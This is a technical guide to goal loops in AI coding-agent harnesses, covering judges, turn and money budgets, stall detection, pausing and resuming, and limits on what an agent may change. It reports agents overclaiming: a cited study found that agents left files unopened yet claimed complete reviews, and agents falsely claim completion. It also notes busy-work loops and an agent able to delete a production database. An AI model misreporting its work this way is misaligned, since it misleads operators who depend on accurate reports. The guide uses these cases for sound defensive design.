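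If the judge returns a probability, the team can make a similar trade-off by moving the threshold, at no extra cost per verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges on 292 web runs. The language models that wrote out their answers recognised only 35–65% of the successful runs, and 77–89% of the runs they accepted were real successes. A small decision model with its threshold at 0.5 recognised 88% of the successful runs, but only 65% of the runs it accepted were real successes. Raising the threshold would make that model stricter, but the team has to choose the value from labelled cases because a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different for another model.

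#### Require two agreeing verdicts

Asking the same judge again reduces only random errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a single verdict matched the majority of 50 votes in 86.6% of trials, and that the benefit of adding votes shrank quickly. The majority can still be wrong if the judge misreads the condition each time.

A different model helps more, but the benefit is limited because models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent.

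If two judges each have a false-accept rate $a$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept unfinished work with probability

$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)$$

With $a$ = 2% and $\rho$ = 0.56, the chance that both judges wrongly accept unfinished work is 1.1%, compared with 0.04% if their errors were independent. Requiring both to accept lowers the chance of stopping early over a 20-turn goal from 32% to 20%, but it also raises a false-reject rate of 20% to 27%, because finished work has to satisfy both judges. The correlation comes from comparisons of responses, not agent runs, so a team should replace it with its own figure.

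The second judge adds few calls, because the harness needs its verdict only when the first judge's is "done". Most of the overhead comes from additional false rejects. If these are independent, they add about 0.12 turns per goal, and the second judge is worthwhile whenever an early stop does more harm than one wasted turn. If each additional false reject instead repeats for 15 turns until the budget runs out, an early stop has to do about nine times as much harm as a wasted turn for the second judge to be worthwhile.

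#### Call the judge only when the agent claims completion

This change lowers the total cost of judging and prevents false accepts on turns where the agent says work remains, because the harness skips the judge on those turns. Suppose a 20-turn goal has 18 ordinary unfinished turns with a 1% false-accept rate, one false claim of completion with a 39% rate, and a correct claim on the last turn. A judge that reads every turn stops the goal early 49% of the time. Reading only the claims reduces this to 39% and cuts the number of calls over the full 20 turns from 20 to 2.

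Most of the risk remains because agents often claim too much. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files that fitted comfortably in their context windows. In 67.9% of runs, the agents didn't open every file, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents that stopped before their budget ran out scored only 0.22 to 0.51 on average, depending on the model. The judge for these turns should therefore be as strict as is practical, preferably with access to the files.

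Under this design, an agent that finishes without saying so will keep working. The study of progress reports found that some of the newest models tend not to announce completion. The harness also gets no signal from the judge when an agent is blocked. Calling the judge on every claim and after every fifth turn without a claim would limit both problems and add at most four calls to a 20-turn goal.

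## Setting the continuation budget

Even with a good judge, a goal can run indefinitely if the judge keeps rejecting finished work or the agent never finishes. The harness therefore needs to count turns and stop at a limit, whatever the agent or the judge replies.

### Loops that only a model can end

Developers sometimes leave such limits out. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches the source code of agent projects for loops that can call models or tools repeatedly without an effective limit. It reported 74 such loops in 6,549 Python repositories. Two members of the team read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 of them (91.9%), in 47 projects.

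Those 47 projects are only 0.7% of the repositories, but that is probably an underestimate. The program covers only eight agent frameworks, and the team found seven more loops that it had missed. It also uses a language model to filter its candidates, and two repeat runs found only 64 and 60 of the 68. However, "confirmed" means the code has no effective limit, not that anybody saw the loop run away.

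One of the 68 loops is in an open-source project called bisheng. It handles web searches for models from the Chinese company Moonshot and works like this:

1. The code sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation.
3. The code checks the finish reason, a field that explains why the model's reply ended. If the reason is "tool_calls", or missing, the code goes back to step 1.
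4. Any other finish reason ends the loop.

This probably works most of the time, because models usually stop searching eventually. But if the model keeps requesting searches, the code keeps calling it, and each call costs more than the last because the conversation has grown. The `break` statement only exits the inner loop over the tool calls in one reply, so the outer loop continues. The code has no timeout or maximum number of calls. Adding a counter to the outer loop's condition would fix this.

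The most common fault among the 68 was an unlimited retry, with 17 cases. In the LiteRAG project, for example, the code requests a plan from the model and retries whenever it can't parse the reply or rejects the plan, with no limit on attempts. Unlimited tool-call loops came next, with 16 cases. One is in an assistant published by NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again.

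A goal loop has the same structure as the bisheng code, with the judge's verdict in place of the finish reason. The limit also has to apply to any outer loop that restarts the agent because, as Hou and colleagues point out, a turn cap on the inner agent doesn't bound the restarts. OpenHands allows 500 iterations in a single run by default, and its goal loop can start ten runs, so one goal could take 5,000 iterations without exceeding either limit.

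### Turns, tokens, time and money

A harness can count several things, and each leaves something else unlimited:

| Unit | What it limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | How often the agent starts again | Model calls, tool calls and cost within a turn |
| Tokens | The amount of text the models process | The price of that text, and the time taken |
| Elapsed time | How long the agent works | Spending per minute, especially with parallel agents |
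| Money | The model bill | The time taken, other bills and damage from the agent's actions |

Products define a turn differently. In Hermes, a turn lasts until the agent hands control back. In Anthropic's *agent loop*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, a turn is one model response together with any tools it calls. In its example, an agent runs some failing tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. This takes four turns by Anthropic's count but would be one in Hermes. Even limiting these shorter turns doesn't limit tool calls. The documentation for TanStack's *maxIterations*, a similar cap in another toolkit, warns that one model turn can include many parallel tool calls.

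A token budget tracks the agent's work more closely. It is still a poor guide to cost, because prices differ between models and between input and output, and cached input is much cheaper.

A run can often last longer than its time limit. Strands Agents checks its timeout only between attempts, so a run can exceed the limit by the length of a whole attempt. Docker's agent software counts only the time that agents spend working, not the hours between turns, so its limit can't guarantee that a job ends by morning.

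Operators usually care most about money, but a spending cap may not cover every bill. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a cap in Anthropic's hosted agent service that counts model tokens at public list prices. Money the agent spends on renting a server or buying data falls outside the cap. Budgets also don't protect against harmful actions. An agent can delete a production database for a few cents, and only restricted permissions will prevent that.

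#### One budget for all the agents

An agent that delegates work to subagents can spend several times its own allowance. Vaughan (2026), in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, gives the example of a parent agent with eight workers. If each of the nine agents has a separate $5 cap, the group could spend $45.

Docker therefore gives all the subagents in a run one shared budget. Anthropic also counts subagents' spending towards its dollar cap. According to Vaughan, in August 2026 OpenAI gave a test version of Codex a token budget shared by all the agents in a session. Anyone using an older version or another harness should check whether the budget covers subagents before letting the agent start any.

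### Current defaults

| Product | Default limit | What it counts | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 20 | Agent turns | Pauses the goal |
| Codex | None, with an optional token budget | Tokens | Asks for a summary and records "budget-limited" |
| Mastra | 50 | Answers that the judge has scored | Pauses the goal |
| OpenHands | 10 | Rounds of judging | Ends the goal as "capped" |
| Strands Agents | None, with a warning | Attempts, seconds or both | Ends the run and records the reason |
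| Claude Code | None | Turns or dollars, in non-interactive mode | Ends the run with an error |

Budgets vary more widely among other products. *Goal*, the documentation for Amazon's coding agent Kiro, gives a default of five iterations, each with a round of work and a self-check. *Work Towards an Objective With /goal*, the documentation for the coding agent Command Code, gives a default of 100 model turns and a maximum of 500.

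These numbers aren't comparable because the units differ. If an agent makes 30 model calls before it hands control back, Hermes's limit of 20 turns allows 600 calls. If a model turn in Command Code is a single response, its limit of 100 turns stops the same agent after 100 calls.

Strands Agents has no default limit, which is the riskiest option for developers. The plugin prints a warning when neither attempts nor time is limited, but this is easy to miss in a server log. Strands Agents advises setting at least one limit in production.

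### Adding a hard limit to Claude Code

Claude Code relies on the judge to enforce a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", so the clause isn't a hard limit. The agent reports its progress against the clause each turn, but either it or the judge can miscount, and the harness doesn't correct the count.

Anthropic's *CLI reference* lists two real limits, `--max-turns` and `--max-budget-usd`. Both work only in non-interactive mode, which a user starts with `-p`. Goals also run in this mode, so a script can combine them:

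```
claude -p --max-turns 300 --max-budget-usd 20 "/goal all tests in test/auth pass"
```

The turn limit here is deliberately high. It appears to count individual model responses, so a limit of 20 could stop the run before the judge returns its first verdict.

The command also leaves out the "stop after" clause, because the harness may record a goal as achieved when that clause ends it. When a run reaches a hard limit, the toolkit reports an error code specific to that limit, `error_max_turns` or `error_max_budget_usd`, which a script can recognise.

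Neither flag is available in an interactive session. Claude Code stops an agent that repeatedly answers the judge without calling a tool, but an agent that makes one useless tool call per turn never triggers this rule. Non-interactive mode therefore seems better for an overnight goal.

Operators can also enforce the limit outside the harness, at a gateway that passes requests to the model service. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that can reject a session's requests after, for example, 25 calls or $5. This works with any harness that sends a session identifier with each request. However, the gateway rejects requests with error 429, the usual code for a temporary rate limit, and Claude Code keeps a goal active after rate-limit errors. The gateway's call counter also expires after an hour by default, so an overnight goal could get a new allowance of calls every hour unless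 the operator extends that period.

### Stopping without losing the work

When a goal reaches its budget limit, Codex has the agent summarise its progress and blockers instead of starting new work, and records the goal as budget-limited, never as complete. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI /goal*, calls this a soft stop because the agent wraps up its work instead of aborting mid-edit. He also warns that a single turn that uses a lot of the budget can push the total past the limit before the summary prompt appears.

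The budget also has to cover the final summary. In Anthropic's toolkit, the agent's final text reply counts as a turn. With a limit of three turns, the agent in the four-turn example would fix the bug and see every test pass, but the run would end with an error and no report. Someone who read only the error would think the work had failed.

Two thresholds therefore seem sensible. At about 90% of the budget, the harness prompts the agent to leave the work in a consistent state and write its summary. At 100%, it stops the agent unconditionally. The gap should be large enough for a realistic repair, since an agent halfway through a migration may need a full turn just to make the code compile again.

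Hermes has a simpler design. After the last permitted turn, it pauses the goal, shows "20/20 turns used" and tells the user how to resume or clear it. The work and the conversation are kept, but the user has to work out what is left to do from the agent's last reply and the judge's reason.

OpenHands returns the judge's last verdict, including its description of what is missing. According to OpenHands' *Conversation Goals*, an interrupted goal can be resumed, but one that has reached its cap can't. To continue, the user has to set a new goal in the same conversation. This is slightly inconvenient, but it makes the user look at the result before paying for more work.

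#### A ten-cent budget

Avilla demonstrates a pause with an agent told to write a report on vendors of software-monitoring tools and to keep researching until it was confident that the report was complete. Avilla set a cap of $0.10, deliberately too low. By the time the session paused, the agent had made 11 tool calls in about 14 seconds and spent $0.12, but had not written any of the report.

The overspend occurred because the service checks the total between model requests, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes. Anthropic warns that subagents can add to the excess before they stop. Two extra cents don't matter on a $20 budget, but a single request with a very long context can cost much more than that.

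Avilla then raised the cap to $5. The session resumed without a new message, and the agent finished the report at a total cost of $1.83, about 18 times the original cap. This was a staged demonstration, not a runaway loop. It shows that a budget can be too small for any useful work, and that this mistake does little harm if the pause preserves the session.

On this service, a session that starts without a budget can never gain one, and removing a budget is permanent. Amounts are in cents, so a developer who enters "10" sets a cap of ten cents, not ten dollars.

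### Why twice the turns cost more than twice as much

An agent's model usually reads the whole conversation again at every call, and the conversation keeps growing. Suppose it starts at $C$ tokens and grows by $g$ tokens per turn, with one model call in each turn. Over $n$ turns, the model reads

$$nC + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. With $C$ = 20,000, $g$ = 10,000 and $n$ = 20, the first term is 400,000 and the second is 1.9 million, for a total of 2.3 million. Ten turns would need only 650,000, so doubling the number of turns multiplies the input by 3.5.

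Most turns include many calls. If the agent makes 30 calls per turn and the conversation grows by the same 10,000 tokens per turn, it reads about 72 million tokens in total. Both agents have a 20-turn limit, but the second reads 31 times as many tokens.

#### What caching changes

Model services can cache the part of a prompt that hasn't changed since the last call and charge less for reading it again. BUZZ AI, a company that resells access to models, prices cached input at 10% of the normal rate. In the example with one call per turn, only 210,000 of the 2.3 million tokens are new. The other 2.09 million cost as much as 209,000 ordinary tokens, so the input bill is the same as for about 419,000 ordinary tokens, 82% less than without caching. This ignores any extra charge for writing to the cache and assumes that the cache doesn't expire between turns.

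Caching works only if the beginning of the conversation stays the same. This is one reason Hermes adds its continuation prompt to the end as an ordinary message. According to Nous Research, a 20-turn goal therefore uses the cache just as well as 20 turns of normal conversation.

Cached tokens still take up space in the context window, and some harnesses count them in full towards a token budget, so it helps to check how a harness counts them before choosing a number. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for controlling Codex from another program, uses a sample budget of 40,000 tokens. If cached input counted in full, the agent in the example would exceed that budget on its second call.

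#### Starting each attempt afresh

A harness can also prevent the conversation from growing. Strands Agents has an option that restores the conversation to its starting point before each retry and adds only the latest feedback. Over twenty attempts with one call each, the model would then read a little over 400,000 tokens, even without caching. This option suits work whose progress is visible in files, but it is a poor choice for an investigation because the agent forgets which explanations it has already ruled out.

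The formula also overestimates the input if the harness summarises a long conversation along the way.

### When resuming resets the counter

In Hermes, `/goal resume` sets the turn counter back to zero. Nous Research presents this as a way to work in measured chunks, which is reasonable if the user reviews the work at each pause. But a user who resumes three times has allowed

$$20 \times (1 + 3) = 80$$

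turns, although the screen never shows more than 20. The cost grows faster than the number of turns. In the example with one call per turn, 80 turns would read 33.2 million tokens if the harness never summarised the conversation, more than 14 times as many as the first 20.

Other products start their counts again at different points:

| Limit | What starts the count again | What keeps it |
|---|---|---|
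| Turns in Hermes | `/goal resume` | Closing and reopening the session |
| Dollar cap in Claude Code | Resuming a session in a new run, or clearing the conversation | Further messages in the same conversation |
| Token budget in Codex | A new objective | Pausing, resuming or changing the budget |
| Judging rounds in OpenHands | Setting a new goal | Resuming an interrupted goal |
| Budgets in Docker | A new session, or a restart of the server | Further messages in the same session |

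Careful users can reset the usage count in Codex without meaning to. If they add a missing requirement to the text of a goal, Codex treats the edited text as a new objective and usage returns to zero. A program can read the tokens used so far and subtract them from the new budget.

A restart can also erase a count unintentionally. Docker keeps its counters in memory, so if the server crashes and restarts, a resumed conversation gets a full new budget. In Claude Code, resuming a session resets the turn count, the timer and the token baseline, and the dollar cap excludes spending from before the resume, according to Anthropic's *cost tracking*.

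A cap on the whole goal therefore needs its own counter. The harness can keep two counts for each goal, one of turns since the last resume and one of all turns since the user set the goal. Resuming should reset only the first. With a limit of 20 on the first and 60 on the second, the user can resume twice, and a third resume fails until somebody raises the second limit. The same method works for tokens and money.

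The total matters most when software resumes paused goals. A script that resumes every one effectively removes the limit, because no person looks at the work between allowances.

### Choosing a budget from past runs

Teams that already run goals have better evidence than any product's default. The following method needs about 20 finished goals of a similar kind.

The first step is to record how many turns each goal took until the work was actually complete. The loop may end later than that, because some runs continue after the judge wrongly rejects finished work. Claude Code shows the duration, turns and tokens of an achieved goal, and Anthropic's toolkit reports turns and cost even for most runs that ended at a limit. The toolkit's basic usage field covers only the main agent, so a team that uses subagents needs the totals by model instead.

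The limit is then the number of turns within which 90% of the goals finished, plus one or two for repairs and a summary. In a made-up example, 18 of 20 goals finished within 14 turns and the other two took 19 and 37. A limit of 16 would have paused those two goals. Raising it to 40 would have let both finish, but every goal that gets stuck would waste 24 more turns than under the lower limit. If one goal in ten gets stuck, that is an average of 2.4 extra turns per goal.

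The better limit depends on how long a paused goal would wait for someone to resume it. During the day, somebody can resume it within minutes, so 16 is probably the right choice. A pause at 1 a.m. may waste seven hours, so the higher limit makes sense overnight if the team can afford the extra turns.

If a run stopped at an earlier limit of 20 turns, the team knows only that the goal needed more than 20. Leaving such runs out makes goals appear to take fewer turns than they do. It helps to resume a few of these runs with a higher limit. If most of them then finish, the old limit was too low. If hardly any do, more turns probably won't help, and the team should look at the completion condition or the judge.

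The money cap can be much looser because it is meant to stop runs that have gone badly wrong. It can be higher than the cost of the most expensive successful run, with room for one large response and any subagents still working. If ordinary goals regularly reach the cap, it is too low or turns have become more expensive, for example because the model changed.

A team without past runs has to start from a guess. Vaughan suggests 100,000 to 500,000 tokens for a small fix and 2 to 10 million for a large migration, but gives no measurements. In the example with one call per turn, 500,000 tokens would run out on the ninth call if cached input counted in full. It is safer to run three or four typical goals under supervision with a low spending cap, raise the cap whenever the work looks sound, and base the first real budget on the recorded costs.

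## Pausing, waiting and resuming

A budget eventually stops a stuck agent, but the harness can often detect much earlier that another turn won't help, for example because the model service is down or a build is still running. It should then start no new turns but keep the goal, so that work can resume once the obstacle is gone.

### Detecting a stalled loop

The simplest sign of a stall is a turn without a tool call. The agent hasn't read, changed or run anything, so the judge will probably return the same verdict as before. OpenAI's guide to goals describes the strictest rule based on this sign, under which Codex suppresses the next automatic continuation after a single continuation turn without a tool call.

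It is unclear whether Codex still does this. OpenAI removed the rule in version 0.129.0, but Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* describes a similar check in the source code a month later, which suppresses a continuation if the previous one produced no "counted autonomous activity". Anyone who depends on the rule can check for it by setting a goal that the agent can only answer in words and counting the continuations.

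Claude Code waits longer, returning control to the user only after several such turns in a row. The threshold is presumably the usual limit of eight for stop hooks, which, according to Anthropic's hooks guide, the user can raise with the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_STOP_HOOK_BLOCK_CAP`. Anthropic says the judge resumes after the user's next prompt.

Agentica pauses a goal after three consecutive turns in which every tool call failed, and records the reason as `tool-stuck`. One successful call resets the count. A turn in which the agent only thinks neither adds to the count nor resets it.

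These two rules catch different stalls. Suppose an agent can't push its code because a password has expired:

| What the agent does every turn | Claude Code's rule | Agentica's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a new password and calls no tool | Stops after about eight turns | Never applies |
| Tries to push again and fails | Never applies | Pauses after three turns |
| Tries to push again, then lists the files successfully | Never applies | Never applies |

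A harness can use both rules at almost no cost, since it already has the record of tool calls.

Codex also relies on the agent itself to decide when a goal is blocked. According to instructions reproduced on the Chinese developer site CSDN for the tool that changes a goal's status, the agent may mark a goal as blocked only after the same obstacle has lasted for at least three consecutive goal turns, and not merely because the work is hard or slow. If the user resumes the goal, the count starts again. This keeps the agent from giving up at the first error, but it means the agent takes three turns to report an expired password, and another three if the user resumes without replacing it.

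#### Busy work

The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to detect, because the agent is active and some of its calls succeed. For example, the agent in Park and Choi's sign-up experiment stayed active, but most of its changes brought no gain.

The harness has to compare results between turns to detect busy work. It could save a fingerprint of the working folder and of the output of any checks, and pause after three turns that produce nothing new. If it compares each fingerprint with all the earlier ones, it also catches an agent that keeps making and undoing the same edit. But this rule would wrongly pause an agent that spends its first few turns reading a large codebase, so it only suits work where every turn should change something.

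If the goal is to reduce a number, the harness can track the best result so far. Let $b_t$ be the lowest measurement up to turn $t$. The harness pauses when

$$b_{t-k} - b_t < \delta$$

which means that the best result has improved by less than $\delta$ over the last $k$ turns. In a made-up run of the latency goal, the first six turns measure 180, 135, 134, 136, 133 and 134 ms. With $k$ = 4 and $\delta$ = 3 ms, the harness pauses after turn 6, because the best result was 135 at turn 2 and is now 133. That saves up to 14 turns of a 20-turn budget.

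The margin $\delta$ should be larger than the normal variation between benchmark runs. Even then, the agent may be halfway through a rewrite that will bring a large gain two turns later, so a person should look at the work before deciding whether to continue.

### Sorting errors by what would fix them

A turn can also fail because the model service returns an error. The agent then has no finished reply to judge, and Claude Code triggers a separate event, `StopFailure`, instead of running its stop hooks. This event has error types, such as `overloaded` and `billing_error`, so an operator can attach a script that alerts somebody only about errors that a person needs to fix.

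Claude Code's own response depends on whether the fault is likely to go away by itself. It clears the goal after four kinds of failure that Anthropic says the user has to fix:

- The service rejects the user's login.
- The account has run out of credit.
- The conversation no longer fits in the context window, even after automatic summarising.
- The chosen model isn't available.

After any other error, the goal stays set. In interactive sessions since version 2.1.269, Claude Code retries up to three times after a server overload or a dropped connection, then pauses. It pauses immediately after an API rate limit, a subscription usage limit or a hook that ended the turn, because a retry would only produce the same error. A script that runs goals non-interactively should have its own retry rule.

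Clearing the goal seems more drastic than necessary, since a pause would prevent further failed turns just as well. If a login expires, the user has to log in again and re-enter the condition, because Claude Code doesn't restore cleared goals when the session reopens. Long conditions are therefore worth keeping in a file. Claude Code does keep the goal if the desktop app or a cloud session manages the login, since the host can restore access without the user.

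"Rate limit" can mean that the server is busy for a few seconds or that the user has used up an allowance that resets in hours or days. When the server is busy, Claude Code now retries within the turn for subscribers, with increasing delays, according to Anthropic's release notes. For used-up allowances, the desktop app gained an option in August to retry the interrupted turn when the session limit resets, but not when the weekly limit does (Anthropic, 2026). Excluding the weekly limit seems sensible, because after several days the project may have changed and the user may no longer want the work.

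An error is more dangerous if the harness reports it as a result. In July, Anthropic fixed a fault in which subagents reported API errors, such as hitting a usage limit, as successful results. A parent agent that had delegated a security review could have received an error message marked as a success, and a judge model reading the conversation might have accepted it. The harness should store errors separately from results and keep the goal open if any required subtask ended in an error.

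### Waiting for work in the background

Sometimes the agent just has to wait. Suppose it pushes a change and the build server takes 25 minutes to test it. The judge correctly returns "continue", and the agent checks the server, sees that the tests are still running and ends its turn. If each round takes a minute, a 20-turn budget runs out before the tests finish. The stall rules don't help, because every check is a successful tool call.

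#### Hermes: a verdict of "wait"

After each turn, Nous Research's Hermes harness shows the judge the background processes that the agent started, with their commands, running times and recent output. If the agent can't make progress without one of them, the judge returns "wait" and Hermes parks the goal. While the goal is parked, Hermes doesn't call the judge or prompt the agent, and no turns count against the budget.

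The judge also chooses what ends the wait:

| Wait on | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A background session | The process exits or prints a pattern chosen in advance | A build tool that reports success and keeps running |
| A process ID | The process exits | A test run |
| A delay | The time is up | The cooldown after a rate limit |

With the first option, the agent should choose a pattern that covers failure as well as success. If it watches only for "BUILD SUCCESSFUL" and the build fails, the pattern never appears.

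A wait on a process or session ends after 30 minutes even if the process is still running, so a forgotten watcher can't park the goal forever. A four-hour test run would reach this cap about seven times. If the judge parked the goal again each time, the wait would use about seven turns, a large share of a 20-turn budget but far fewer than checking every minute would use. Nous Research gives no such cap for delays.

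The user can override the judge with `/goal wait`, followed by a process ID, or end any wait with `/goal unwait`. Hermes accepts only live processes on its own machine, so to wait for a remote build server, the agent has to start a local command that watches it.

#### Claude Code: deferred evaluation and check-ins

If a subagent or a background command is still running when a turn ends, Claude Code skips the judge's evaluation. It sends the agent the result when the background work finishes, and the judge runs at the end of the next turn that ends with nothing still running.

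A command that hangs would block the goal indefinitely, so after 30 minutes Claude Code starts a check-in. It lists the running tasks and asks the agent to read their output and to fix or stop any that are stuck. The second check-in comes after twice the first interval, and later ones after four times the first interval:

| Check-in | Time since the previous one | Time since the wait began |
|---|---|---|
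| First | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Second | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Third | 2 hours | 3 hours 30 minutes |

Further check-ins would follow every two hours, but in an idle interactive session Claude Code starts at most three between the user's prompts. If a command hangs at 11 p.m., the agent checks it at 11:30, 12:30 and 2:30, then doesn't check again until the user sends another prompt. If the command is only slow, the agent still gets the result when it finishes.

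The user can change the first interval. If it is $m$ minutes, the check-ins come after $m$, $3m$ and $7m$ minutes. For a test suite that normally takes 12 minutes, setting $m$ to 20 would catch a hang sooner without interrupting ordinary runs. Setting $m$ to 0 turns off the check-ins, but it also turns off the automatic retries after errors, which users may not expect.

Non-interactive sessions don't have idle check-ins. Claude Code delivers a check-in there only when a turn ends with the work still running, so an agent waiting for one hung command may never get one. This is a drawback of the mode the previous section recommended for overnight goals because of its hard limits. A simple remedy is to give each background command its own time limit, for example `timeout 45m ./integration-tests.sh`.

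The fixed rule also causes problems with programs that are supposed to keep running. If the agent starts a development server to test a web page and leaves it on, the rule, read literally, prevents the judge from running after any later turn, so the goal can't end until something stops the server. Hermes handles this case better, as long as its judge can distinguish a server the agent is using from a build the agent is waiting for. In Claude Code, adding "stop every background process you started" to the condition helps.

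#### Where the timer runs

Codex doesn't seem to have a waiting state. Shi lists six statuses (active, paused, blocked, complete, budget-limited and usage-limited), and none of them means that the goal will resume automatically when a build finishes. The user can pause the goal by hand. A separate program could also pause it through Codex's app server, then reactivate it when the build server reports a result.

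A waiting agent resumes only if whatever is meant to wake it is still running at that moment. According to its November release notes, Anthropic (2026) added a warning that a timer set with Claude Code's `/loop` command, which wakes the agent repeatedly, stops when a cloud session's container stops. The warning includes an offer of a loop that continues after the container stops. The notes also report a change for agents that set their own wake-up times. If an agent didn't schedule its next wake-up, Claude Code used to schedule a fallback, but now the loop ends. This saves money when the agent has finished, but an agent that omitted the wake-up by mistake will never wake up.

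### Who may pause, stop and restart a goal

Agentica gives the user's messages priority over continuation prompts, as Hermes and Codex do. In Hermes, the judge also runs after turns that the user starts, so the loop ends if one of those turns finishes the job.

If a user sends `/goal pause` to Hermes from a messaging app while the agent is working, the current turn continues, and the command only prevents the next one. To interrupt the current turn, for example when the agent is about to delete the wrong folder, the user needs `/stop`. Hermes also rejects a new goal in the middle of a turn and tells the user to stop the agent first, because a continuation of the old goal could compete with the new one.

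Interrupting the agent pauses the goal in Codex and Agentica. In Claude Code, stop hooks don't run after an interruption, so the judge doesn't immediately send the agent back to work. But Anthropic doesn't describe the goal as paused. The judge will presumably run after the user's next message, even if it's an unrelated question, and the agent may then return to the goal.

Claude Code has no command for pausing a goal, and `/goal stop` clears it. People who switch from Codex may try `/goal pause`, but Anthropic doesn't list "pause" as a control word, so the command would presumably replace the current goal with a new one whose condition is the word "pause".

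#### What the agent may change

Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal in Codex. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, by the developer 60ke, quotes the source code that enforces this. The tool for changing a goal's status accepts only "complete" and "blocked", so the agent can't use it to resume a goal. Without this limit, an agent could restart work that the user had paused.

Agentica also lets the agent pause a goal, for instance when a credential is missing, but not change the objective, clear it or raise the budget. Letting the agent pause seems reasonable, since both products already let it mark a goal complete, which is riskier. An unnecessary pause leaves the goal idle until the user resumes it, whereas nobody may notice if the agent wrongly marks a goal complete.

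Codex also does not continue automatically after work that only produces a plan. Otherwise, if a user asked for a plan while a goal was active, the agent could go on to carry out the plan.

On messaging platforms, where several people may share one agent, Hermes lets only a configured administrator add a quality gate. This makes sense because a gate runs a shell command. But other users can still list, remove and clear gates, which Nous Research justifies as a means of recovery. Someone who isn't an administrator could therefore remove the check that the tests pass and be unable to restore it. A team that relies on gates should restrict who can remove them, or run the important checks again outside Hermes.

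#### GitLab moves its goal loop to the server

GitLab first built a prototype of `/goal` in its command-line client, Duo CLI. The client called a small judge model, wrote the continuation prompts and decided when to continue, pause or stop. GitLab plans to move all of this to the server that runs its agents, according to *Governed, goal-driven workflow*.

With the loop in the client, GitLab would have to build it again for its code-editor extensions and its web chat. GitLab also can't apply one policy on how many rounds an agent may run or what counts as done, or observe all the runs in one place. So in the new design, the server decides whether to continue and saves checkpoints, and `/goal` in the client only starts the process.

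For an organisation, the server seems the better place to run the loop. Users can't remove a limit by editing a local setting, and the loop doesn't depend on one person's laptop staying open. But a fault in the service can stop everyone's goals at once. A developer working alone on a local project gains much less from running it there.

Under the plan for the first release, GitLab 19.3, command-line users should be able to stop, update or redirect a running goal. On GitLab's runners, the machines that execute jobs without a user present, GitLab assumes that the agent is fully autonomous and leaves suspending and resuming for later, possibly until 19.5. Until then, runs on these machines need especially strict limits on time and permissions because nobody is watching them.

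GitLab also wants its agents to be able to choose a goal loop themselves when a request seems to need several turns. The user should at least see that this has happened. Claude Code proposes a condition that the user can accept or decline, which seems safer because a loop the user didn't ask for can cost much more than a single answer.

### Saving the goal and resuming it

To resume safely, the harness has to save the text of the goal, its status, the reason for the last stop, any criteria and checks that the user added, the resources used so far, and whatever the goal was waiting for. Hermes saves the contract, subgoals, gates and wait condition along with the goal. erbanku's *Codex /goal Implementation* describes a database table in an early version of Codex that held one goal per thread, with its status, budget and running usage counts. OpenAI later connected the goal tools to a dedicated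 store.

Shi explains that Codex records the token count when a turn starts and later adds only the increase since then to the total. Without this baseline, it would count some tokens twice or miss them.

None of these records shows what has happened in the project since the goal stopped. A colleague may have merged changes, or the build may have finished. After a long break, the agent should therefore inspect the current state first, and the harness should rerun the executed checks before accepting any earlier result. Hermes rechecks waits and drops a wait condition if the process has exited. Operating systems reuse process numbers, though, so after a reboot the saved number could belong to a different program. If Hermes doesn't detect that, the 30-minute cap limits the delay.

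A crash in the middle of an action is harder to recover from. If the agent sends an invoice and the harness crashes before saving the result, the saved record won't show the invoice, and the agent may send it again. For actions that can't be undone, the harness should record the intended action before carrying it out. After a crash, it should check with the outside system whether the action happened.

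#### Should a goal restart by itself?

The products answer this differently, and their documentation leaves some cases open:

| When the session reopens | Codex | Claude Code | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal was active | Restores it "when appropriate" | Restores it as active | Restores it as active |
| The user had paused it | Stays paused until the user resumes it | No pause command | Stays paused |
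| The goal was complete | Can be restored as a record | Not restored | Still recorded as done |
| The goal was waiting | No waiting status | Not specified | Restores the wait if it still applies |

Restoring an active goal doesn't necessarily start a turn. Claude Code and Hermes normally run the judge at the end of a turn, so the loop probably restarts only after the user's first message, which may have nothing to do with the goal.

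Codex used to reactivate paused goals when the user reopened a thread. OpenAI changed this in version 0.129.0. *Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that someone who reopens a session for unrelated work now doesn't accidentally restart an expensive goal. When the user reopens a session in Agentica, it pauses even an active goal and waits for an explicit `/goal resume`.

Agentica's rule seems the best default when a person opens the session, because confirming takes one command and gives the user a chance to notice that the goal is out of date. Programs that manage Codex can offer a similar chance, because OpenAI's app server lets them read a stored thread without resuming it.

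If a server restarts after a crash at 2 a.m. and nobody is there to confirm, the harness can reasonably resume the goal automatically, provided the crash was recent, the work is easy to undo and the budget for the whole goal still applies. It should also limit how many times it does this, perhaps to two, because the goal may have caused the crash. For example, a test that uses up all the memory will do so again every time the agent runs it.

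### What to do when a goal pauses

Most pauses need a specific repair, and resuming the goal without it will often lead to the same pause again. The harness should therefore show the cause next to the resume command. Earlier sections explain some of the pauses in the table in more detail.

| Cause | How the harness can tell | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent only writes replies | Several turns without a tool call | Read the judge's last reason, then supply what is missing or clarify the goal |
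| Every tool call fails | Three such turns in a row | Read the errors and repair the tool or its permissions before resuming |
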